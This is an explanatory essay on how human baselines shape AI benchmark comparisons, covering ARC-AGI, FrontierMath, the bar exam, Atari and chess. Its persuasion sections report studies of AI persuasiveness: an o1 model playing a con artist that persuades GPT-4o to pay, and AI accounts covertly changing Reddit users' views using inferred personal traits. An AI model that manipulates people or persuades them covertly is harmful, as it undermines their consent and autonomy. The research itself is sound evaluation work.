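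ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge, so no profession is the obvious comparison group. Human scores still range from 64% to 100%.

Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) states that people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution could solve over 97% without much effort. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested a much less select group of 1,729 workers from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most were given five puzzles, with three attempts at each. On the public evaluation puzzles, which are generally easier than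 the hidden ones, the average success rate was 64%.

In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 76% of a similar hidden set for about $200 per puzzle, and 88% for about $20,000 per puzzle. Both scores were well above the average crowd worker's and well below those of the two selected solvers.

LeGris and colleagues also report that 98.8% of the evaluation puzzles were solved by at least one worker. This is close to the selected solvers' scores, but it measures whether anyone in a group of about ten people solved each puzzle. If 30% of people can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one of ten solves it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A group can therefore score nearly perfectly even if its members' individual scores are modest.

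The same thing happens in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles in person, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. They still report that people can solve 100% of the final puzzles, meaning that at least two people solved each one. They guaranteed this result by removing every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved from the evaluation sets. If ten people tried a puzzle that only 30% of people can solve, it would pass this filter 85% of the time.

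*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best program in that year's contest solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. People had solved, on average, about two thirds of the selected puzzles they attempted. The program scored far above that average but below the 100% that the human testers reached as a group.

The third version consists of small video games without instructions, and it counts how many actions a player needs. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests with more than 450 members of the public, about ten to a game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The foundation first used the second-best player's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it switched partly because one lucky early choice could set a standard that no amount of good reasoning would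 match.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The comparison with the median understates this result, because each level's median excludes the people who failed it. In the public game sp80, for example, only two of twelve players finished the last level, and the slower of them sets the baseline. A system that beats that player outperforms 11 of the 12 people who tried, or 92%. (The conversion formula gives the same answer, with *q* equal to 2/12 and *e* to 1/2.) In r11l, another public game, all ten players finished, so beating the median means outperforming only half of them.

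Across the 25 public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC Prize is also correct that humans can solve 100% of the games, but an ordinary person playing one would probably not finish it.

### Eight teams of mathematicians

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In March 2025, Epoch held a contest to find out how well people do on it. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares the teams with o4-mini, then the leading AI system on the benchmark.

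| Who | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weakest team | 13% |
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini | 22% |
| Best team | 26% |
| All eight teams combined | 35% |

The AI solved five of the 23 problems, about half a problem more than the average team. The best team solved six, and all teams together solved eight, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. With so few problems, these scores all fall within a small range.

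Epoch thought the average was too low as a human baseline and the combined score too high. No team had experts in all four advanced subjects, so the average partly reflects how Epoch divided the experts among teams. The combined score gives people eight attempts at each problem and the AI one. When Epoch later ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the full benchmark, it solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 43% at least once in eight runs. Pooling eight attempts therefore added 14 points for GPT-5, compared with 16 for the people. The similar gains may be a coincidence because the two sets of problems differ, but comparing eight pooled teams with a single AI run clearly favors the people.

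Epoch also estimated how the teams would have done on the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level problems. Reweighting the results by difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined teams' score to 52%. But the same method gives 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, and an error that large makes the human estimates doubtful too. Newer AI systems have since scored well above all of these figures, so the choice of human baseline mattered here mainly in 2025.

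### Why human scores move

A human baseline can shift depending on who volunteers, what skill and training they have, how much time and incentive they get, and which tools they may use.

Volunteers differ from non-volunteers, and people who finish a study differ from those who quit. In the crowd-worker study, 242 of the 946 people who took the harder set of puzzles left before the end. Counting all their remaining puzzles as failed lowers the average from 64% to 56%, and counting them all as solved raises it to 69%. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic. In *FrontierMath competition*, Epoch AI invited people to sign up for the mathematics contest and warned that it might have to select among them. Most participants came from the Boston area, where few mathematicians specialise in analysis, so a contest in another city might have gone differently on some problems.

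Training made a large difference on the bar exam, but it doesn't always. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between participants' success at the puzzles and their self-reported occupation, programming experience or mathematical background. A baseline of professional programmers would presumably have been similar to theirs.

Time and incentives can matter as much as ability. *HumanVQA* tested people and 20 AI models on the same questions about images. One group of people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, and their accuracy was 67%. Another group read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, and their accuracy was 81%. Thirteen of the models beat the first group, and six beat the second.

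ARC Prize offered its players $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, on top of a fixed fee of over $100. This led a few players to rush through the games and abandon the hard ones to try more easy ones. ARC Prize reasonably excluded those sessions, but any rule for removing people who don't try also tends to raise the baseline. In Epoch's contest, participants were short of time. Those who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and Epoch thinks people would improve substantially with more hours.

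The comparison also depends on what tools people can use. V*, one of the image tests in *HumanVQA*, asks about tiny details in large pictures. Its creators had reported a human score of 99%, but the participants in *HumanVQA* scored 61% even with unlimited time, probably because they saw the pictures at a fixed size and could not zoom in. On the bar exam, people had to work without books, while GPT-4 had been trained on a huge amount of text and in effect took the exam open-book.

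Medicine has a similar problem. CheXNet and the radiologists it competed with both worked without the patient's history or a side view of the chest. This was a fair test of which reads a single image better, but it doesn't show whether a hospital would make fewer mistakes with the system than with a radiologist who has the full file. The restriction puts radiologists at a greater disadvantage because they usually rely on the missing information.

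The machine's score depends on its working conditions too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar increase for an earlier model. Human players can remember their own reasoning between moves, which is an argument for using the second set-up, although they can't improve their memory by changing a setting.

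The wording of the instructions can also change a model's percentile, even when the comparison group stays the same. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice half of the bar exam with only a request to answer each question, and then again with detailed instructions and worked examples. The share of correct answers rose from 71% to 80%, which moved GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who had passed.

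Readers can allow for such differences only if they know about them, and published reports often omit them. Of the 101 reports on image benchmarks that *HumanVQA* audits, 28 give a human score without stating how many people took part. *HumanVQA* notes that the studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the reports.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, includes a checklist for human baselines. It asks developers to state

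- how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the developer recruited them;
- how the people scored, and how their test differed from the AI's;
- the conditions of the human test, including which resources people could use;
- if there was no human baseline, why one would not have been appropriate or feasible, and what the developer used instead.

These items cover most of the problems in the cases above. The first would have required GPT-4's developer to disclose that the comparison group for the bar exam was mostly people who had failed in July. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked spring 2025 reports from three leading AI developers against the whole standard, which includes human baselines as one part. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few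 were in none of the reports.

### A cross-section of people or the professionals

A representative sample is the natural choice for testing whether a machine has an ability that ordinary people share. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To test that, the foundation needs people who are new to the task rather than expert players of its games. With a broad sample, researchers also don't have to decide who counts as a professional.

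An ordinary person can be the right comparison for specialist work as well. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer, and would otherwise write to the landlord unaided, gains from any system that writes a better legal letter than an ordinary person, even if most lawyers would write a better one.

Professionals are the better comparison when the system would take over work they now do, or when someone would otherwise need to hire one. A firm deciding whether to let a system draft its contracts needs to know how the system compares with the firm's own lawyers.

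Evaluating a single system may require both novice and expert baselines. In a test of dangerous biological knowledge, comparing the system with novices shows whether it answers more questions correctly than most of the people who might misuse it, while comparing it with experts shows whether it could replace the specialist those people would otherwise have to recruit.

It is hard to compare a system with experts using a general sample, even a large one, because few of the people in it are experts. In a random sample of 1,000 people, about five would outperform a system at the 99.5th percentile, but by chance the number could easily be three or eight. If experts are 1% of the population, three would put the system at the 70th percentile of experts and eight at the 20th. Testing 100 experts directly would give a much more precise estimate with a tenth as many people, if researchers can recruit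 them and those who agree are typical of experts.

A comparison with professionals must use people who do the job. Candidates who pass the bar exam are closer to that group than February's repeat takers, but most are just starting their careers. GPT-4's 45th percentile is its rank relative to people who are about to become lawyers. Comparing it with lawyers who have ten years' experience would require testing those lawyers, preferably on the work they do rather than on an exam they last studied for a decade ago.

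## Persuasion: from forum commenters to professional persuaders

Researchers have compared AI persuaders with Reddit commenters, paid laypeople, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In December 2024 OpenAI found that its models fell short of superhuman persuasion when compared with users of a Reddit forum. Three months later another team placed AI replies at the 99th percentile of users on the same forum. In 2026 AI beat every group of experts in a much larger study. The models improved over that time, but the studies also measured different things.

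### OpenAI's test with Reddit replies

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with about four million members. A user posts an opinion, for example that guests should take off their shoes, and other people try to change the user's mind. If a reply succeeds, the user awards it a "delta".

In the system card (safety report) for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) describes a test that uses this forum. It had five steps.

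1. OpenAI collected existing posts from the forum.
2. It collected persuasive replies that people had written, to serve as the human baseline.
3. It prompted its models to write replies of their own.
4. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 of these ratings and compared the AI scores with the human ones.

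GPT-4o and three o1 models all scored roughly in the 80th to 90th percentile, below OpenAI's 95th-percentile threshold for "clear superhuman performance". OpenAI concluded that o1 writes about as persuasively as people do but "does not outperform top human writers".

The evaluators were bystanders who judged how persuasive a reply seemed, so a reply could score well without changing anyone's opinion. OpenAI ran three other persuasion tests on o1, but only the ChangeMyView test produced a score relative to people. The results OpenAI reported for the other three compare models with each other. In one, o1 played a con artist and persuaded GPT-4o to pay in 27% of conversations.

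### A percentile of replies

OpenAI defined its "percentile" as the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply, which statisticians call the probability of superiority. This can be far from the model's percentile among humans, which is roughly how OpenAI suggested reading it. If all people were equally persuasive and their replies varied only by luck, a slightly more persuasive AI might score 51% despite ranking above every person.

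The size of the gap depends on how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between people. Call that share *s*. The rest of the variation is between replies by the same person, who writes well on some days and badly on others. Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve, and that the AI's replies vary as much as one person's do. If the AI's average reply is as good as that of a person *z* standard deviations above the average persuader, then

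probability of superiority = Φ(*z* × √(*s* / (2 − *s*)))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. The 2 − *s* is the variance of the difference between the two replies, with the total variance of human ratings set to 1. The human reply contributes 1, and the AI reply contributes 1 − *s*.

OpenAI did not report *s*. If it were, say, 20%, the square root would be exactly one third, so a persuader three standard deviations above average would get the score we would naively expect from someone one standard deviation above.

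| Rarity of the persuader | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|
| the median person | 50% |
| one in 10 | 67% |
| one in 100 | 78% |
| one in 740 | 84% |
| one in 16,500 | 90% |
| one in 2.5 million | 95% |

Under this assumption, a model that scores 82% is at about the 99.7th percentile of people. To reach 95%, it would have to match a persuader rarer than one in two million. The best persuader in a city of a million would probably fall just short of "clear superhuman performance".

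These figures are sensitive to *s*. If half the variation is between people (*s* = 50%), a score of 82% puts the AI at about the 94th percentile, and a score of 95% requires being as persuasive as about the top one in 460 people. The probability of superiority equals the percentile among people only if *s* is 100%, meaning that each person's replies are all equally good. A heavier tail would also make the rarities at the bottom of the table less extreme.

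A five-point scale creates another problem, because many pairs of replies must get the same rating. OpenAI did not explain how it counted ties. If a tie does not count as a win, and 10% of the human replies get the top mark, even a model that always gets the top mark can't score above 90%. OpenAI had chosen the human replies in this test for being persuasive, so top marks may not have been rare.

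OpenAI's conclusion about top human writers therefore does not follow from its result, because a score between 80% and 90% could come from a fairly good persuader or from one of the best in a large town.

### What became of the test

OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in January 2025 for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* still listed persuasion among four categories of risk and rated it "Medium". OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy only models rated Medium or below after it had added safety measures.

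OpenAI dropped its persuasion category on 15 April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its rules on dangerous capabilities, tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria but did not specify which ones it fails. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

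In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its "research categories", the risks it studies without setting thresholds. An anonymous safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than a risk like help with a chemical attack. The difficulty of interpreting the ChangeMyView score gives that argument some support, but it is also a reason to build a better test.

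OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still leave out persuasion and rate the models on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Persuasion returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, and nothing in it replaces the 95% threshold. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring models in use to testing them beforehand.

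### An undisclosed experiment on the forum

While OpenAI was collecting ratings from bystanders, another team posted AI replies on ChangeMyView itself and counted how many won deltas. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports this experiment, which ran from November 2024 to March 2025 with approval from the University of Zurich's ethics committee.

The researchers screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. In each case, the AI wrote 16 drafts, and a model acting as judge picked the best in a knockout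 tournament. A researcher checked the text for harmful content, and an account posted the winning draft, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | Percentile among users | Percentile among "experts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 17% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Trained on winning comments | 9% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human | 3% | | |

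These percentiles do rank the AI among people. The team calculated each user's delta rate over the previous year and compared the AI's rate with theirs. "Users" were people who had commented at least 30 times that year, which excludes occasional visitors. "Experts" were users who had also won at least 30 deltas before the year began. They are successful hobbyists, and presumably few of them persuade people for a living. The team nevertheless cited the Morris scale to suggest that its result was approaching thresholds tied to existential risk.

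The same data show that the probability of superiority can reveal little about rank. When one personalised AI reply and one human reply are picked at random, only the AI's reply wins a delta in 17.5% of pairs, only the human's does in 2.2%, and the other 80% are ties, nearly always because neither wins. Counting each tie as half a win gives a probability of superiority of 58%, so a system at the 99th percentile of regular users would look barely better than average on OpenAI's scale.

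OpenAI probably chose human replies that had won deltas as its baseline. If so, the data suggest that its models were being compared with roughly the best 3% of direct replies on the forum.

The individual delta rates are noisy. Someone who posted exactly 30 comments needs six deltas to pass the AI's 18%, because five would give 16.7%. A person whose true rate equaled the AI's would get six or more only 46% of the time. A person with a true rate of 10% would do so by luck about 7% of the time. This noise widens the spread of observed rates, so it probably makes the AI's rank look slightly lower than it really was.

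The AI's own rate is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 25% for personalised replies. A rate of 13% would fall between the 89th and 99th percentiles of users, and between the 75th and 97th percentiles of experts.

Human and AI replies also differed in effort. If the quality of drafts followed a bell curve and the judge always chose correctly, the best of 16 would on average be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical draft. A commenter could also write several drafts, but few people would write 16 for a forum reply. The study therefore compares a careful automated process with whatever effort people put into a hobby. This is the right comparison for predicting what AI accounts could do to a forum, but it favours the AI as a test of whether people could argue as well if they tried.

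The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the team discarded 583 of them, more than half, because the posts had since disappeared. If people who lost an argument were more or less likely to delete their posts, the delta rates would be biased.

The people who awarded the deltas had not agreed to take part and did not know they were arguing with a machine. The team planned to tell the forum only after the experiment ended, and reported that in four months no user had voiced a suspicion that an AI wrote the comments. The secrecy made the setting realistic, but it denied participants a choice, including those whose personal traits a model had inferred to help change their minds. It also makes the result hard to check, because presumably few ethics committees would approve a repeat.

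### From laypeople to champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested AI against much stronger human persuaders, with participants who had consented. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers worked mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

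In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive AIs were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information.

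| Human group | People | Preparation | Shift in attitude, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

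The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy proposals that everyone argued for, and they could earn up to £1,000 in prizes plus a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

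For coaching, the debaters used a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their old conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1. The last two rows of the table show a smaller drop, from 4.6 to 4.1, because the 4.6 pools the AI's results across three experiments and the 4.1 uses only one.

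Changing the human comparison group nearly halves the AI's lead, but the AI stays ahead. On the bar exam, by contrast, GPT-4 fell from the top tenth to below the median as the comparison group got stronger. The order of the groups also suggests that being a professional doesn't guarantee greater skill. The canvassers, who persuade people for a living, did about as well as laypeople selected through a tournament, and no better than the debaters, who had mostly argued for sport.

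### Speed and length

The elite debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human length and speed, with replies that averaged 55 words and arrived after 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The likely reason is the amount of information. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. A persuader's share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

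Whether this is superhuman persuasion depends on whether speed is part of the skill. If the comparison requires equal time and tools, the AI only tied with coached champions. Even at human pace, it moved people about twice as far as random laypeople did, if results from separate experiments can be compared. But a political campaign using AI has no reason to slow it down, so the full-speed result is the better guide to what the campaign would get.

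The human persuaders' pace was partly a result of the experiment's design. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Outside an experiment, a canvasser could paste in paragraphs prepared in advance, which might close some of the gap, since the AI's lead seems to come largely from volume.

### Real money and lasting effects

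The fourth experiment measured persuasion in money, which, unlike attitude ratings, does not have an arbitrary unit. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a chat with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for this charity between 2016 and 2023, so this was familiar work for them. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

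That makes the AI more than three times as effective, though the ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Most people also give away pennies from a survey bonus more readily than they agree to a monthly direct debit, which is closer to what fundraisers usually want.

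The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a clear effect on donations from a new £1 bonus 4.5 months later.

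### How rare a better persuader would be

Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI's average of 13.9 points, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. They also estimated that a new persuader drawn from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI.

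That last figure comes from a fitted curve. For each group, the researchers estimated the average effect and the standard deviation between persuaders. They assumed that the true effects follow a normal distribution and calculated the chance of an effect above the AI's 13.9 points. That chance was highest for the selected laypeople, at 0.09%. Given their average of 7.2 points, this implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points and puts the AI about 3.1 standard deviations above their average.

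The tournament gives a rough check on that spread. On a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The selected laypeople beat the random ones by 2.5 points, so if selection alone explains the gap, laypeople's skill has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, since a tournament also picks some people who were just lucky. But the selected group also had more practice and better pay, so the true figure could be smaller.

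For the elite debaters, the bell curve gives an absurd answer. The statistical model showed no measurable difference between them, so the researchers substituted a spread of 0.7 points, taken from all the groups together. That puts the AI eight standard deviations ahead of the average debater and implies that fewer than one debater in a quadrillion would beat it, which a sample of 56 people can't establish.

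If the selected laypeople's effects are instead lognormal, with the same average and standard deviation, the chance that a new one beats the AI rises from 0.09% under the bell curve to about 0.8%. The difference is much greater for larger effects. A persuader who shifts attitudes by 20 points would be one in 760 million under the bell curve and one in 7,400 under the lognormal.

The experiment can't show which curve is right. Even with perfect measurement, a sample of 87 people from the lognormal would include nobody better than the AI about half the time. Without any assumption about the curve's shape, finding nobody better among 87 people rules out, at 95% confidence, only that more than about 3.4% of the population sampled is better than the AI. For the 56 debaters, the limit is about 5%.

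Measurement was also imprecise, since each selected layperson had only about 11 conversations. The method allows for this by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average, but this would also lower the estimate for a real prodigy. Assuming that single conversations vary by 15 points around a persuader's average, a selected layperson who was truly 10 points better than the group would typically appear only about 2 points better.

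When the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were statistically significantly higher than the AI's. They attributed this to chance, which they expected to produce about 16 such results. But that figure assumes that all 318 people were exactly as persuasive as the AI. Most were evidently much worse, so chance should have produced fewer than 16, which weakens the researchers' explanation.

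The AI still beats nearly everyone in these groups at this task, and the uncertainty is only about whether a few people could match or beat it. Even under the lognormal, more than 99% of the selected laypeople would lose to it.

### Salesmen, cult leaders and the spoken word

Some people who write about AI risk think those few are the ones who matter. They see the height of human persuasion in the rare salesman, politician or cult leader who can get people to hand over their savings or change their whole lives. If one person in 100,000 has such a gift, a tournament with 1,154 entrants has about a 1% chance of including at least one. Even if an AI beat every entrant, we would then learn little about how it compares with such people.

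It is not clear, though, that such people would do well in a 14-minute text chat about British policy. A cult leader's success may depend on months of contact, isolation from friends and family, or the choice of vulnerable followers. It may also depend heavily on reach. A preacher who addresses ten million people and converts one in a thousand gains 10,000 followers, but that success rate is far below the 3% of an ordinary reply on ChangeMyView. Such fame is weak evidence of skill in any one conversation, for the same reasons that book sales are weak evidence of writing ability.

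The objection does show that "persuasion" covers several tasks, and these studies tested a narrow one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants had volunteered for online surveys, that the persuader and the listener were strangers, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. Doctors writing to patients, or friends writing to each other, start with trust that neither the canvassers nor the AI had.

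Using text may also have put the human side at a disadvantage. The canvassers presumably learned to persuade by talking, and rapport may matter more in person. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies that suggest otherwise. One found that video adds only a little to the persuasive effect of political messages, and the other that attentive, non-judgmental listening over video adds nothing.

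Speech would at least limit both sides to roughly the same number of words. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people commonly speak at around 150, and an AI speaking at a normal speed would need about two minutes to deliver one of its 294-word replies. The tie at human pace may therefore be a better guide to a spoken contest than the AI's lead in text.

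## Comparison with the best human

Beating the best human seems like a firmer standard than beating 95% of people, because it doesn't require choosing a percentage and no human outperforms a system that meets it. It works well when researchers know who the best person is, as in chess. For most tasks they don't, so they use the best person in their sample.

### The best of a sample

Draw *n* people at random from a large population, and then draw one more. Each of the *n* + 1 people is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the newcomer beats everyone in the original sample with probability 1/(*n* + 1). On average, then, the best of *n* people outperforms a fraction

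*n*/(*n* + 1)

of the population. The best of four people is on average at the 80th percentile, the best of 19 at the 95th and the best of 56 at the 98th. The persuasion experiments tested 19 canvassers and 56 elite debaters. If each group was a random sample of its kind, an AI that beat every member had passed something close to a percentile threshold.

Any particular sample can be far from the average. If a percentile is written as a fraction *x*, the chance that all *n* people fall below it is *x*^*n*. The chance that four randomly chosen radiologists are all below the median radiologist is therefore 1 in 16. The best of 19 people has a 5% chance of being below the 85th percentile and a 5% chance of being above the 99.7th.

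If output follows a bell curve, it hardly matters which high performer is used as the benchmark. A mail carrier at the 99.7th percentile delivers only about 1.3 times as much as one at the 85th. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, a worker at the 99.7th percentile produces seven times as much as one at the 85th. The best person in a profession of 50,000 would typically produce about 30 times as much as the best of a sample of 56, compared with 1.3 times for mail carriers.

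Burnell and colleagues found it hard to put a margin of error on a maximum. This difficulty applies to the best person's score rather than their rank. For a random sample, *x*^*n* gives the uncertainty in the rank, but converting a rank into a score requires knowing the shape of the tail.

### Atari scores and world records

Video games offer a way around the sampling problem, because players have sent their best scores to public record lists for decades. Researchers have long trained AI agents on about 60 games for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. The agents learn by trial and error from the points they win. To compare games with different scoring, researchers use

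normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is the score of a professional game tester after about two hours of practice. Many papers have treated anything above 100% as superhuman.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) applies the same formula to the human world records for 58 games. The records had a median of about 4,400%, and a few enormous ones raised the mean to about 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median of 200%, so it looked twice as good as a human. When the world records replaced the tester's scores in the formula, Rainbow's published results had a median of only 4.2%.

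They also built a stronger agent and removed the usual 30-minute limit on each game, since record holders had often played for hours. In the median game, the agent's score was 3.1% of the way from that of random play to the record, and it beat four of the 58 records. Some failures came from the training method, which, as with many agents, treated all rewards as equal in size. In *Bowling*, the agent therefore learned to knock down pins one at a time instead of trying for strikes.

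Researchers disagree on what to call the human in the formula. Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual baseline "beginner", while *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls it "expert" because the players were professional testers. Both labels are defensible, since the testers play games for a living but had only two hours of practice, presumably far less than a record holder.

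Agents have improved greatly since then. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games tested. The agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) beat 24 human world records on 57 games. A 2025 dissertation, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, measures both agents against the records and reports a median of 44% for Agent57 and 65% for Fan and colleagues' agent. An agent can therefore beat the standard human baseline on every game and still be less than halfway to the record on most of them.

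World records are a harsh standard, however, because a record is the best single game anyone has submitted, while researchers usually average an agent's score over many games. An agent that played exactly like the record holder would therefore usually score below the record. But agents practise far more than humans do. The 200 million frames that Toromanoff and colleagues used for each game amount to about 39 days of non-stop play.

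The records have not replaced the old baseline. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026) still uses a scale on which 1 is the usual human reference. General-purpose models that process images and text may be much further from the records than specialised agents are. *AtariBench* (2026) compared several such models with agents trained on one game each, and the specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games, although each test lasted only 30 seconds.

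### Beating a champion

In two-player games, an AI can play the best human directly. StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, shows how far a high percentile can be from the top. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa 5–0. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the result showed a high professional level rather than the highest. DeepMind's 2019 tests on the game's public ladder put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players, which on a ladder of 100,000 would leave 200 players above it.

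AlphaStar's standing also depends on the rules. Korzekwa points out that it compares less well with people if it is not allowed to give commands faster than a human can. Similarly, in the persuasion experiments, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human speed.

A best-human standard can depend on one exceptional person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes the 1994 match between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, and Chinook officially won. It never beat Tinsley, who was far better than the next-best player. When he died the following year, the level needed to beat the best living human dropped sharply, though Chinook had not improved.

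A match can also be too short to settle who is better. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006. That year the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, above Kasparov's 2851 and Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest rating any human had reached by 2020. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. People and programs mostly play in separate pools, so their ratings are not strictly comparable, but taken literally, the 676-point gap over Carlsen's peak means the program would outscore him by about 49 to 1.

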